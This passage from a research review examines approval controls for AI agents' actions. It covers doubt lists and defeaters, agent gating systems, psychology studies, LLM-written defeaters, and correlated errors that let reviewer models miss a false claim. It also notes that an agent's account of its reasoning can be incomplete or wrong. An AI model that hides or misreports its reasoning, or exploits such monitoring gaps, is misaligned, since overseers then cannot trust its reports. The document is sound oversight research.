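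*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that can deny a company agent's action, send it to a person for review or allow it. A matching prohibition always overrides a permission. If required evidence is missing, or the system doesn't recognise the action, the action goes to review. The system also checks whether evidence is current, properly signed, from a source with authority and free of contradictions. It requires particular types of document, so ten weak documents can't replace a missing approval.

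The system wrongly allowed none of 60,000 computer-generated cases. Without the evidence check, it wrongly allowed 29% of them. But the researchers generated the correct answers from the same kind of rules that the system enforces, so the test mostly shows that the software works as designed.

A second test used 150 invented cases based on European and Austrian law, which two people labelled independently. They would have allowed 80 of the actions, but the system sent 30 of those to review. These are false holds, sound actions held back because the system wrongly left a doubt open, and each one takes some of a reviewer's time. The system again allowed nothing it should have stopped. Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary language model given the same cases, also allowed no unsafe actions and made only four mistakes in total. On these cases, the strict rules caused extra holds without preventing any more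 unsafe actions than Gemma did, though a set of 150 cases could easily miss rare unsafe actions.

VeriWeave Govern can also show what would change a decision. In one example, it allows an action, then reports that the action would go to review if a supporting document were removed, and would be denied if secret data were sent outside the company. This is much like writing down what would make an approval a mistake, except that the system can only describe changes its existing rules cover.

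### What these systems leave unquestioned

Like eliminative argumentation, all three control systems list what an action needs and check the items one by one. They seem to have been developed independently of that method, since their papers cite no work on assurance cases. SafeActBench cites none either.

| System | If evidence is missing | What it checks about the evidence | Who writes the list |
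|---|---|---|---|
| ECLoop | Holds the action up to three times, then releases it | Whether the agent looked, and sometimes what happened | The agent's own model |
| Evidence-carrying agents | Asks if the action is reversible | Its source, and whether separate checkers agree | The designers, with experts approving lists for new tools |
| VeriWeave Govern | Sends the action to a person | Its age, signature, authority and consistency | The company |

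They differ most in how far they check whether the evidence is reliable. ECLoop can confirm that an agent opened a file, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may misunderstand what it read. The other two would be more likely to catch an undermining defeater such as D3, the possibility that the query ran on an old copy.

None of them checks whether the evidence, even if sound, is enough to justify the action. D5 is a doubt of this kind, since it would remain even if the query's output were accurate. Any of the systems could enforce a check for D5 if someone added it to the list. But the list leaves out the inference rules behind its requirements, so nothing prompts anyone to look for cases where a rule fails.

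The list itself gets even less attention. In ECLoop, the model doing the work also writes the list, so it may leave out the same things it would overlook while editing. But Zhang and colleagues did measure this problem, using 12 new tools for which experts had identified 50 necessary facts. A language model working alone found 46% of the facts, or 88% when the researchers accepted looser matches. Reaching all 50 took further testing and an expert's approval. In another test, the researchers deliberately removed facts from the lists, and every unsafe action got through.

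ECLoop also discards conditions that software can't check. If a test restore needs an engineer, D4 could therefore disappear from the list before the agent has done anything. In eliminative argumentation, D4 would stay on the list as a residual doubt, and the approver would still see it.

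## Whether people find more problems when asked for doubts

Someone has to think of D4 before anyone can keep it on a list. Eliminative argumentation assumes that asking people for doubts helps them find problems they would otherwise miss. The best evidence for this is one company's experience with its operating system. Psychologists have also run controlled experiments, but most measure whether people become less overconfident, not whether they find more problems.

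### The QNX operating system

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system for products such as cars, where a software fault could hurt someone. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how the company changed the way it prepares assurance cases. QNX prepared cases for the system in 2010, 2012, 2013, 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the auditors were satisfied every time. For each case, the engineers drew a conventional diagram of claims and evidence for the auditors, and expressed the same argument as a network of probabilities to convince the company's own safety engineers.

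For the 2018 certification, the engineers kept the diagram but also recorded every doubt they had about the claims, the evidence and the inference rules. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. QNX fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others required slower changes to the way the company worked, so QNX sent thirteen concession requests to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In a concession request, a company admits that it doesn't fully comply with part of a standard and sets out a plan to fix this.

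One of the problems concerned static analysis. QNX programmers who submit a code change for review must also publish the results of a static analysis of the new code. In earlier years, the engineers writing the case had asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the engineers instead asked the programmers to think of a time when someone had broken the rule. Some replied that they always published results for the first version of a change, but not always for a version corrected at a reviewer's request, and that this had bothered them for a while.

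The engineers found two other problems by doubting things that had seemed sound. QNX regularly sends customers a document about bugs that could affect safety. The engineers considered whether it might be incomplete, inaccurate or late, and found that it was sometimes late. They also doubted the tests in which QNX deliberately introduces errors into the system, and couldn't show that these errors resembled the random ones that occur in real use.

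Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all three problems, but they hadn't. In the static analysis example, the programmers already knew about the gap, and the new question gave them a reason to mention it. Hobbs thinks they would have reported a serious safety issue anyway, but this concern had seemed too minor to mention.

A before-and-after report from the company itself can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of other changes. By 2018 the engineers had written six cases for the same product and had two more years of experience with it. A fresh team doing a conventional review might have found the same problems, and nobody wrote a conventional case that year for comparison. Most of the engineers' doubts turned out to be unfounded, but Hobbs doesn't say how many they raised or how many problems each earlier case had uncovered. Companies that tried the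 method and found nothing would have had little reason to publish.

The thirteen concession requests are the most convincing part of the account, because a company has little to gain from telling its certifier about problems that don't exist.

### Interviews with 19 practitioners

Few companies publish their experience with assurance cases, which often contain trade secrets. Diemert therefore looked for practitioners through professional contacts, invited 29 people and interviewed 19. The 19 had worked in assurance for an average of 16 years. Twelve had used defeaters and generally considered them valuable.

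One of the twelve recalled that their organisation had used "eliminative induction" and found "something like 25 problems" it had not seen before. This may be the QNX case again, so it shouldn't count as a second success. QNX used the same name for the method and found a similar number of problems.

Practitioners named two difficulties with defeaters besides not knowing when to stop. The first was deciding whether to keep a doubt in the argument after resolving it. Some thought that keeping it increases confidence, because readers can see how the engineers dealt with it. Others worried that readers who don't know the method would see a list of doubts and criticise the system unfairly. The second was deciding whether to write a concern as a doubt or as a positive claim.

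Diemert also asked about methods for assessing confidence in general, including reviews, checklists, calculations and defeaters. Thirteen of the 19 participants said the extra work was a barrier to using these methods. Seven mentioned a poor safety culture, in which people may not welcome an assessment that finds more problems to fix. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods. One participant said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number." Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system.

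These are opinions, and nobody counted how many problems people found using each method. The participants also came from the network of a researcher who works on eliminative argumentation, so defeaters are probably less common among practitioners in general than in this group (12 out of 19).

### Writing down reasons against an answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people judge their own knowledge more accurately after writing down reasons against their answers. Paid volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They then estimated the probability that their chosen answer was right, from 50% to 100%. The researchers measured overconfidence as the average estimate minus the percentage of answers that were right.

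In the first experiment, people answered ten questions in this way. For another ten, they first wrote every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the second experiment, other volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table compares each group's results with and without written reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between how confident people were and how often they were right, so a lower figure is better.

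| What people wrote | People | Overconfidence, without and with reasons | Calibration error, without and with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 68 | 9.1 and 2.8 points | 0.022 and 0.005 |
| One reason for their answer | 66 | 9.8 and 9.4 points | 0.020 and 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 55 | 7.4 and 5.2 points | 0.015 and 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 68 | 6.7 and 5.7 points | 0.012 and 0.006 |

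Listing every reason reduced overconfidence by about two-thirds. Listing one reason in favour made almost no difference, probably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. Listing one reason against reduced calibration error by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in overconfidence could have been due to chance. People also found it hard to list reasons against their answer. Koriat and colleagues excluded another 11 people from that group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour.

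Writing one reason for an answer and one against it didn't produce a significant improvement, which surprised Koriat and colleagues. They noticed that the reasons against often only qualified the reasons for. However, calibration error fell by 0.006 both in this group and in the group that wrote only a reason against, so the experiment is weak evidence that the two tasks differ. Another 44 people wrote a reason for each possible answer before choosing one, and they didn't improve either.

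An approval request that gives the agent's reason and then asks for a doubt is similar to the task with one reason of each kind. After reading "backup confirmed", an approver might write "unless the backup missed a few records" and never ask whether anyone has restored a backup. Asking for the doubt before showing the agent's reason may be better, although the result from the 44 people gives no support for this.

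In the first experiment, people also rated the strength of each reason. Their confidence correlated strongly with the strength of the first reason for their chosen answer (0.66) but hardly at all with the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). Listing reasons made people less confident overall, but a strong objection to an answer seemed to count no more than a weak one. Similarly, an approver might write down D4 and then approve the deletion anyway. Software that holds the deletion while D4 is open would prevent this.

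Asking for contrary reasons may also have just signalled to the volunteers that they should lower their estimates, without giving them a better sense of how much they knew. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) suggest this possibility in *Categorical Confidence*. In the first experiment, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better after they listed reasons, but this improvement could have been due to chance. If asking for doubts only makes approvers warier of every action, they will stop more bad actions but also cause more false holds.

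### Lawyers, premortems and missing evidence

The technique did less well with professionals making predictions about their own work. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to choose a case heading for trial, state the minimum result they would count as a win, and estimate their chance of achieving it. Some of the lawyers, chosen at random, listed reasons they might fail before making the estimate. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and listing reasons did not improve their calibration.

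Lawyers have to argue for their clients with conviction, which may make their confidence harder to shift. They may also have already known their cases' weaknesses. An engineer who built an agent and wants it to succeed could be in a similar position, while an approver from another team might be easier to influence.

The lawyers' task resembles a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and then explains why. But the lawyers only considered why they might fail, so this wasn't a direct test of premortems. The first experiment by Koriat and colleagues partly resembles analysis of competing hypotheses, a method in which intelligence analysts compare each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. But the experiment used a quiz with two possible answers to each question and no new evidence, so it is weak evidence of how well that method works.

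Another approach is to ask people what they don't know. Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that people are often overconfident because they neglect missing evidence. In their first study, participants who thought more about unknowns while answering trivia questions were less overconfident. In two more studies, listing unknowns before stating their confidence made participants less overconfident. A record of doubts prompts similar thinking, because it has a column for whether the evidence is in hand. An approver who sees "No" beside the test restore can notice that evidence is missing without having to invent an objection.

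### Whether asking for many doubts can backfire

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. Koriat and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people about this bias didn't reduce it, but having them explain how things could have turned out differently did.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, reported the opposite. They gave 79 students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Most of the students also read who had won, and then estimated how likely they would have thought that result if they hadn't known it. Students who never learned the result gave it an average likelihood of 48%. Among those who did, the average was 58% for students who wrote nothing first, 54% for those who first listed two ways the war could have gone differently,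 and 68% for those who had to list ten.

The explanation was that people find it hard to think of ten alternatives and take this difficulty as a sign that few exist. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz reported a similar effect when participants listed 12 thoughts instead of four, but not when participants blamed the difficulty on their lack of knowledge. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) then proposed that thinking of 12 ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of three ways to succeed. If that were true, requiring an approver to list a dozen doubts could make a bad approval more likely.

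There are serious reasons not to rely on these results. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan after another researcher questioned his data, and journals retracted eight of his papers (Retraction Watch, *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*). One of the eight was about how easily thoughts come to mind when people judge the past. Sanna asked a journal to withdraw another, from 2003, because "the data were invalid" (Retraction Watch, *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna*, 2012).

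The 2002 study had not been retracted when the psychologist Uli Schimmack examined Sanna's remaining work in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (Replication Index, 2021). He looked at nine effects from Sanna's papers, including those in the 2002 study. All nine were larger than one standard deviation, which is unusually large for this kind of research, and chance was very unlikely to explain the difference. Schwarz replied that he still expected the pattern to replicate, but he had not been present when the hindsight experiments were run.

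Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, studied the broader idea that people judge by how easily examples come to mind. They combined 263 studies in which people listed either a few examples or many, and found a medium-sized effect. They estimated that publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, could account for up to a third of it.

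Some large replications found no effect. In the best-known original experiment, by Schwarz and colleagues in 1991, people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour than after recalling six. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports a failed replication of this experiment with 661 participants. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large national sample. The assertiveness experiment was the only one that failed to replicate.

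We shouldn't limit the number of doubts just because a long list might still reassure some people. Even taken at face value, the 2002 study doesn't show that a short list helps, since the students who listed two alternatives did not differ significantly from those who listed none.

### What to ask before a quick approval

Time is the most obvious obstacle to using these techniques for approvals. When Koriat and colleagues asked for every possible reason, people had about three minutes per question and wrote about three reasons. Approvers in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took less than 40 seconds to make the whole decision. People can't write a useful list from scratch in that time, so someone would have to prepare the doubts for each action class in advance, or a language model would have to suggest them.

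The QNX example suggests making the questions specific. The programmers had to recall one occasion when they or their colleagues had broken a particular rule, which is easier than thinking of everything that might be wrong with an operating system. For the deletion, "Do you have any doubts?" would probably get a quick no, but "Can you think of a customer who should have two records?" might remind someone of the firm the company bought, and so lead to D5.

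It also matters who answers. The QNX programmers knew about the gap because they did the work every day. An approver who has never worked with the imported records lacks that experience, so the company should put the question about those records to the staff who handled the import. The staff could answer it once for the whole action class instead of every time an agent proposes a deletion.

A few specific doubts may therefore work better than many general ones, but none of these studies tested this on approvals. Koriat and colleagues found the largest improvement with the most thorough list, although their two experiments used different groups. A direct test would randomly assign approvers to see no doubts, a few specific ones or a long list while they reviewed a mixture of sound and faulty actions. It would count both the faults they caught and the sound actions they wrongly held.

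The experiments also leave out checking the doubts, which may be the most helpful part of eliminative argumentation. The volunteers and the lawyers wrote down their reasons and then gave a number, without checking anything in between. An approver who raises D4 can have an engineer restore the backup, and the result is useful even if raising the doubt did not improve the approver's own judgement.

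## Whether language models can write the doubts

When agents propose more actions than people have time to think about, a language model is the obvious candidate to write the doubts, since it can list twenty in a few seconds. Checking whether they are the right doubts is harder, and researchers have mostly done this for assurance cases, not for agents' actions.

### Early tests on assurance cases

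*Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using language models to find defeaters in 2023, because engineers who use eliminative argumentation can still miss important ones. In the first test, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a set of 22 questions about the method, such as what types of defeater it uses. Two researchers graded the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model could clearly answer questions about the method, but this test didn't require it to find any real defeaters.

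In *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues had the model write doubts about nine fragments of published cases. Eight concerned the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), from its own beam, and one concerned air traffic control. The prompt sometimes included an example of a defeater, background on the system, or both. The researchers compared the model's doubts with those in the published cases, and two assessors rated how reasonable the model's were.

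| What the prompt included | Similarity in meaning to the published doubts (1 = identical) | Reasonableness (1 = totally reasonable, 5 = unreasonable) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.63 | 4.72 |
| One example | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| Background | 0.57 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.60 | 3.89 |

The first two rows have almost the same similarity score, but the assessors found the doubts in the first row close to worthless and those in the second moderately reasonable. So similarity to an expert's wording is a poor sign that a doubt is useful.

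The published cases also tested only part of the skill of writing doubts, because 16 of their 20 doubts were rebutting and only two were undercutting. D4 and D5, the two doubts still open for the 40,000 customer records, are both undercutting.

In *CoDefeater* (2024), Gohar and colleagues tested an older model, GPT-3.5, on the LHC case and a case about a drone's battery. The model fully matched more than half of the experts' doubts and missed fewer than 15%. It also produced five new ones, along with some that were repetitive or far-fetched. The doubts it missed depended on unstated assumptions or knowledge of the system that the prompt didn't supply.

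Current models are far more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The reason for the misses still matters, because even an excellent model can't identify an old import of customer records if its input doesn't mention one.

### How many suggestions experts kept

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) put the 2023 proposal into practice by having GPT-4 write 171 doubts about two industrial cases, the LHC system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of those cases confirmed that 25% of the doubts were reasonable or pointed to real errors.

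Viger (2025) reports in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk to safety practitioners, that about 52% of the doubts gave concrete information on what was wrong, where in the argument it was and why it mattered. About 5% were beyond repair because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions to them. About 23% of the doubts in that study came only from the people and 30% only from the model. The practitioners thought the tool was especially useful as a check after their own first attempt.

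They also found the doubts "easy to review", but Viger doesn't report how long this took or what share of the suggestions were repeats. If a quarter of the suggestions are useful and each suggestion takes two minutes to assess, an expert spends about eight minutes for each useful doubt found. That is a short time when assessing a particle accelerator, but many times longer than people typically spend on an approval.

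Viger argues that a model's mistakes are fairly harmless here because they create false doubt instead of false confidence. This is true of each individual doubt, though a false doubt can still cause a false hold. But a whole list can create false confidence, because an approver who sees twenty doubts, all removed, may conclude that someone has examined the deletion thoroughly, even if D5 was never on the list.

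Experts also disagree about which suggestions are good. In the 2024 study, two reviewers scored each doubt from 0 to 2 on what, where and why. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) measured the reviewers' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On why the cruise-control doubts mattered, the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75, slightly fewer than expected by chance. A figure such as "25% useful" therefore depends a good deal on who is judging.

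Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the scoring, and tested it mainly on 92 doubts that the reviewers had disagreed about. It gave the top score in 169 of its 184 ratings for "what" and "why" (92%), while the reviewers gave it in 55% and 68% of theirs. Its average score for matching the reviewers was a respectable 0.84, but a program that always gave the top score would have agreed with at least one reviewer about nine times in ten. The software wouldn't save an approver much work, because it lets nearly everything through.

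### When the agent doubts its own work

The agent that proposes an action can write doubts about it with the least additional computation, since it has already processed the whole session. The session may also contain information that the request leaves out, such as the fact that the agent skipped a check.

However, models often miss their own mistakes. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models corrected an error much more often when it came from outside than when the same error appeared in their own output. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measured it at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%.

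The models could evidently find many of these errors once something made them look again. A request for doubts might work the same way, which is a reason to ask the agent. But many of the errors were in mathematical reasoning, where the written work contains everything needed to find the mistake. An agent that has never read about the imported records can't discover D5 by rereading its own work. Looking again also doesn't always help with agents' tasks, as Xu and colleagues found when a model reviewed its own fixes.

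An agent's list may also leave out things that affected its decision, because a model's account of its own reasoning isn't necessarily complete. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Whether a second model makes different mistakes

A second model isn't checking its own earlier answer, but it may still make the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even those from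 different companies.

This affects models that review other models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates models more accurate than itself, since it can't recognize correct answers to questions it gets wrong. A company that uses a cheap model to review a stronger agent might therefore get false holds as well as missed problems.

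Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to err in the same places, even when the researchers used each company's more advanced model.

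Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often a second model will miss what the first one missed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the chance if the errors are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Suppose the agent wrongly accepts 10% of false claims such as "the query read the live database". The next table shows how often various reviewers would accept the same false claim. The error rates are invented, but the correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families are averages that Gorbett and colleagues found.

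| Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with the agent's errors | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

In this example, halving the reviewer's error rate helps more than choosing a reviewer from another family. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in practice with 15 open models. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. The study read the models' judgements from their internal activity, not their written answers, and with a second method of doing so, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Adding more reviewers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much independent information as two.

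They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Someone asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "the query read the live database" and "the query read an old copy". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But the method misses the error if both accept only the false statement, because two correct models would also accept just one.

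In all these experiments, the models answered questions they were given. Whoever writes a record of doubts has to come up with the questions, and two models might both fail to think of D5. Such omissions seem to be common, as Zhang and colleagues found when a model working alone listed the facts needed to approve the use of new tools.

### Three possible authors for the deletion

In the example of the 40,000 customer records, any of three systems could write the record: the agent itself, a second model that sees the same information, or a second model or program that can gather its own evidence. OpenAI's Auto-review is most like the second. The table gives a rough judgement of which doubts each could raise.

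| Doubt | The agent | A second model with the same information | A second model or program with its own access |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: different people matched as duplicates | Likely | Likely | Likely, and it can compare tax numbers |
| D2: live orders refer to the records | Likely if it knows how the database links orders to customers | Likely if the transcript shows those links | Likely, and it can search for open orders |
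| D3: the query ran on an old copy | Unlikely if it mistook the copy for the live database | Likely only if the transcript shows which database the query read | Likely, because it can read the query's log |
| D4: nobody has test-restored a backup | Likely, as a common worry about backups | Likely, for the same reason | Likely, and it can look for a restore report |
| D5: the matching rule fails on imported records | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if it finds that some records came from another firm |

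All of the agent's misunderstandings carry over into its list. If the agent thinks one person should never have two records, it won't question a matching rule based on that idea.

A second model with the same information can question the plan more freely, but anything false or missing in the transcript will affect its review too. If the agent wrote "connected to the live database" when it had connected to a copy, nothing in the transcript may reveal the mistake. Both models may also assume that one person needs only one record, because they learned from similar text.

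An author with its own access could find the mistake about the copy, and it has the best chance of finding D5. It might check where the records came from and see that several thousand have a different source. But a model could see this and still treat the records as duplicates because the names and tax numbers match. An ordinary program wouldn't share the agent's reasoning habits, but it would check only what someone had told it to check. Errors in the company's data, such as a log that gives the wrong database name, would also mislead both.

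Access to evidence therefore seems more valuable than a different brand of model. It also carries some risk, so a company would probably want to give the reviewer read-only access to the database. D4 would then stay open until an engineer ran the restore.

### Fluent doubts and informative ones

Viger compares two doubts about the cruise-control system. The first is that an unconsidered factor somewhere in the case might undermine one of its claims. The second is that the case doesn't consider whether the system can cope with incorrect sensor inputs, which would mean that the test objectives behind a particular claim are incomplete. An engineer can start investigating the second doubt right away, whereas the first could apply to any assurance case.

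Language models write both kinds equally smoothly. For the deletion, a model might write "The agent may not have fully considered downstream dependencies, potentially compromising data integrity." This sounds more professional than "Some of these customers came from the firm we bought", but it doesn't tell the approver what to look for. Viger notes that being specific isn't enough. "The backup server may be in a flood zone" is specific, but checking it wastes time if the server is on the tenth floor.

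A better way to judge a list of doubts is to compare the share of later failures it named with the number of doubts it contained. As an invented example, suppose three authors each write doubts about the same 1,000 deletions, 20 of which turn out to be mistakes.

| Author | Doubts per deletion | Total doubts | Failures named, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5,000 | 12 |
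| C | 25 | 25,000 | 14 |

Author C named the most failures, but it named only two more than B and wrote 20,000 more doubts for someone to check. Ranking the authors by failures named per doubt would put A first, even though A missed 14 of the 20 failures. Keeping the two numbers separate is better because it lets the company decide how many extra doubts it will check to catch one more failure. With only 20 failures, the difference between B and C could easily be due to chance.

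The measure needs a few rules to prevent cheating. The company has to save each list before the approval, so that nobody can add the right doubt afterwards. A doubt should count only if it was specific enough to check. Otherwise, "something may be wrong with the data" would get credit for everything. More than one person should judge whether a doubt counts, because Viger's two reviewers agreed so little, and the judges shouldn't know who wrote it. The source and contributor fields on Gohar and colleagues' Defeater Cards would let a company compare authors over time.

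Counting only later failures would also leave the most useful doubts without credit. If an author raises D5 and a check confirms it before the approval, the company takes the imported records off the list and no failure occurs. The count should therefore include problems that checks confirmed in time, as well as those that emerged later.

Some failures may take months to appear, for example when a customer asks about a contract that the company no longer has. A company that can't wait could plant known faults in copies of old requests and see which authors name them. That would give an answer within days, but the faults people think to plant may also be the easiest for a model to name.

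## What recording doubts costs when agents act thousands of times a day

The list of five doubts about deleting the 40,000 customer records is tiny compared with a full assurance case. Diemert gives the sizes of six published eliminative arguments, counting each claim, doubt and item of evidence as a node. They range from 261 to 503 nodes and average about 370, of which 99 are doubts.

Diemert also modelled the work of assessing confidence in a case with 357 claims and items of evidence. Someone has to judge every item of evidence and decide how belief passes up each step of the argument. If software supplies a sensible default for four steps in five, this takes 416 decisions and about 24 hours. Diemert assumed 5 minutes for each item of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step, choosing both figures by intuition. At those rates, the 416 decisions would take only about 13 hours,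 so the published total seems too high.

Either figure is acceptable for a system that will run for decades, but even 13 hours is far too long to spend on one routine deletion. An approver needs a much shorter list of doubts, and may have to go through such a list hundreds of times a day.

### Estimating reviewer hours

A short formula gives the time people would spend:

reviewer hours = N × f × d × t / 60

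Here N is the number of actions, f is the share that goes to a person, d is the number of doubts that person considers for each action, and t is the minutes spent on each doubt. The table shows the formula's results for 1,000 actions a day.

| Arrangement | Share reviewed | Doubts per action | Minutes per doubt | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks everything | 100% | 5 | 5 | 417 |
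| A person checks everything quickly | 100% | 5 | 0.5 | 42 |
| Software settles three of the five doubts | 100% | 2 | 5 | 167 |
| A person sees only 2% of actions | 2% | 5 | 5 | 8.3 |
| Software settles three doubts and a person sees 2% of actions | 2% | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |

The first arrangement would keep 52 people busy for eight hours a day, and the last would take less than half of one person's day. Most of the saving comes from sending fewer actions to people.

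The 5 minutes per doubt is borrowed from Diemert's assumption about evidence, and real times would vary widely. Reading a log to see which database a query used takes seconds, while a test restore takes an hour or two. Reviews would also take longer if reviewers had to write a rationale whenever they dismissed a doubt, which Gohar and colleagues want so that others can audit the reasoning. The formula leaves out the work of writing the lists and the delay while an action waits.

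### How many actions agents take

A small team using agents can easily reach 1,000 actions a day. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which programmers worked with coding agents. The agents made 2 million tool calls, which are requests to do something such as edit a file or run a command, and nearly nine for every message from a user. At the average of about 111 calls per session, nine sessions would produce about 1,000 calls.

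Other records give lower figures per session. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) contains 28.5 million tool calls from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with an average of 45.6 calls per session. At the peak in April 2026, agents ran about 3,000 sessions a day on these projects, which implies roughly 137,000 calls a day. By September this had fallen to about 840 sessions, or 38,000 calls. Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot agent, and the data excludes private projects.

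The numbers are similar outside software companies. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes workshops for people who maintain biological databases, where an agent made 5,816 tool calls in 153 sessions, about 38 per session. *Codified Context* (2026) reports 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own over 70 days on a single software project.

One person can also supervise several agents at once. According to Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, more than 10% of OpenAI Codex users manage three or more agents simultaneously at some point each week.

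Many of these calls only read files or search for text, and nobody would write five doubts about each of them. There are still too many calls to review every one individually.

### One argument for each action class

A company could write the argument once for a class of actions and reuse it. Suppose two engineers each spend eight hours recording the doubts about deleting duplicate customer records. That works out to 2.4 minutes per deletion if agents propose 400 a year, but four hours per deletion if they propose only four. Reuse therefore helps least with rare actions, which may also be the ones that people understand least.

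The list has to be specific to the class. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, had one reviewer look for doubts in the draft case for an infusion pump, a case with more than 600 elements. The reviewer started with a checklist of five general types of defeater but soon found unguided searching more efficient, because the types were too general to apply to particular claims. The reviewer found 127 doubts, which the researchers then grouped into a more specific checklist. This was one reviewer and one case, but a company could build a checklist the same way from the problems it finds in past deletions.

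A shared list leaves out doubts that are specific to a single action. If the company wrote its list before it bought the smaller firm, the list wouldn't include D5, the doubt about imported records.

The list also needs upkeep. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. An agent's model, instructions and tools can all change within weeks, and any of these changes might introduce a new doubt. Narrower classes fit their actions better, but the company then has more lists to revise.

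### Filling in the argument at run time

Engineers have tried something similar with software that changes its own settings. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method in which engineers write part of the assurance case before the system goes into service and leave placeholders for facts they can't know yet. Whenever the system has to adapt, software analyses the options, chooses one and generates the evidence that completes the case.

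One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that measures the ocean with several sensors. If a sensor slows down or fails, the software looks for a new speed and combination of sensors. The vehicle must still take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors must use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If the software finds no suitable setting within two seconds, the vehicle stops.

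Conditional safety certificates apply a related idea to machines that connect to each other in the field. Engineers approve a set of guarantees in advance, each with its own conditions, and software checks at run time which conditions hold.

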